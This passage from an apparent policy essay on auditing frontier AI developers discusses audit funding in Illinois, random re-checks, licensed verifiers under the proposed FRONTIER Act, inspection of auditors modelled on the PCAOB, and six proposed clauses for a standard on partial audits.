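Illinois already requires large developers to share the cost of administering the law, and lawmakers could extend this levy to cover audits. If each of the 12 developers with safety frameworks needed a $1 million annual audit, the levy would have to raise $12 million a year. It could be proportional to revenue, so that smaller developers pay less than Google.

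Re-checks would take fairly little work. Suppose a second team repeated 2 of the 10 examinations at each developer, or 24 in all. If each took six person-weeks, as METR and Redwood's review at OpenAI did, the total would be 144 person-weeks, or about three people working for a year. An auditor that had falsified one of its 10 findings would have a 20% chance of being caught, and one that had falsified three would have a 53% chance.

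### Competition between verifiers

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of independent verification organisations, supports the FRONTIER Act. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, and that a "competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes" would work better. Licensed verifiers would be free to improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved unreliable.

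The weakness of this plan is that developers would be the verifiers' customers. They would have good reason to choose a licensed verifier that is quick, cheap and undemanding, so a careful one could lose business to a firm that examined half as many commitments. Pollution auditors in Gujarat also competed for clients, with bad results, and X replaced its auditor after unfavourable findings under the Digital Services Act.

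The threat of losing a licence may not prevent this, because catastrophes are rare and bad verification can go years without causing visible harm. If a careless verifier left a developer with a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe, the developer would have an 82% chance of going ten years without one. By then the verifier might have taken most of the market from its more careful rivals. Real-world outcomes are therefore a poor guide to whether a verifier is doing its job, at least for the worst risks.

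The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by letting the government act before a catastrophe. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier seriously departed from its approved plan or if new technology made its methods obsolete. It could also order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. These assessments would be much like the re-checks in Gujarat, except that officials would choose when to order them. The bill would be stronger if it required re-checks of a random share of findings every year, because busy or politically pressured officials may not order many.

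Some of the bill's other incentives are mixed. A verifier could keep its licence after a failure if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives it a reason to report problems, but also to protect its licence by attaching a long list of minor warnings to every report. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Few firms might do the work without that protection, but it leaves the risk of losing their licence as their main reason to be careful.

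Fixed rules on coverage would help make competition among verifiers useful. If every verifier had to examine the same core commitments, plus the same number drawn at random, none could win business by examining fewer. They could still compete on the quality of their tests, which is where Freedman's argument for flexibility is strongest.

### Who checks the auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. It inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 such companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. Its inspectors select some of the firm's audits and review the work behind them. A similar inspector for AI audits, with access to confidential files, could check whether an auditor had tested what it claimed.

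Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would take on much of this role, and the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and whether they were sufficiently independent. California's agency will be able to investigate registered auditors and remove them. It will also take complaints from the public, but outsiders seldom see enough of an audit to know that it was bad. Virginia is considering a licensing system, and Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects a bill there in early 2027.

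Illinois has no equivalent. Its penalties apply to developers, and auditors are personally exposed under the law mainly because the lead auditor must sign the report. An auditor that certified substantial compliance after examining five commitments would risk its reputation only if someone found out how few it had examined.

An inspector of AI auditors could review only some audits, just as the auditors can examine only some commitments. It should therefore choose some audits by risk and some at random, and avoid announcing the choice in advance. It would also need to pay enough to hire people who understand AI development, most of whom could earn much more at AI companies.

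### Clauses for a standard on partial audits

A standard for partial audits needs at least six clauses. The table gives a suggested version of each for a developer with 40 commitments, and the closest existing text. "New" marks a clause that is in none of the AI laws, bills and codes compared above and is instead inferred from the evidence in other fields.

| Clause | Suggested rule | Closest existing text | Status for AI developers |
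|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum coverage | Examine at least 10 commitments a year, and draw no overall conclusion that the sample can't support | Auditors of large EU platforms must assess every obligation | New |
| Mandatory core | Examine the security of model weights and the approval of releases every year | Illinois requires every audit to assess internal controls and the role of senior staff | Partly in law; the choice of these two commitments is new |
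| Random part | Draw at least 5 of the 10 at random after the year has ended | Certifiers choose at least a quarter of their sample at random | New |
| Reasons for gaps | Give one reason from a fixed list for each unexamined commitment | The FRONTIER Act would make licensed verifiers describe material limits on scope and access | Partly proposed; reasons for each commitment are new |
| Maximum age | Count a finding for one year if it is in the core and three years otherwise, or until a material change | The FRONTIER Act would make licensed verifiers report within seven days that a finding no longer holds | Lapse after a change is partly proposed; time limits are new |
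| Refused access | Name the refusal in the public summary and give no credit | The FRONTIER Act would fine developers that withhold access | Penalty proposed; rule for the rating is new |

The minimum sample should be a number of commitments, not a percentage. If an auditor examines 10 commitments at random and finds no breaches, the auditor still can't rule out 9 breaches among 40 commitments or 24 among 100. That is nearly a quarter in each case, so a sample of 10 gives about the same assurance for a long list as for a short one. If a developer has fewer than 10 commitments, the auditor should examine all of them. The auditor should also count the commitments, because a developer could otherwise merge its promises until it had only a handful.

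With two core commitments and five random ones, the auditor would have three places left for commitments it considered risky. Because of the time limits, at least 14 of the 40 commitments would still lack a usable result at any given time, and the standard should require the publisher to show those as unknown. A developer that wanted fewer unknowns could pay for a larger audit, but it should not influence which commitments the auditor added.

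The clause on refused access needs an exception for access that the law forbids, and a quick way to settle disputes, such as the arbitration that Brundage and colleagues propose. Without a quick ruling, a developer could claim a legal obstacle whenever an auditor asked a question it didn't want to answer.

Auditors could adopt all six clauses before any legislature acts. Illinois requires auditors to follow accepted standards and best practices, so a standard that most auditors used would probably influence how courts there judge an audit. But the companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If they finish first, their standards could become the accepted practice for auditing AI developers, including themselves.
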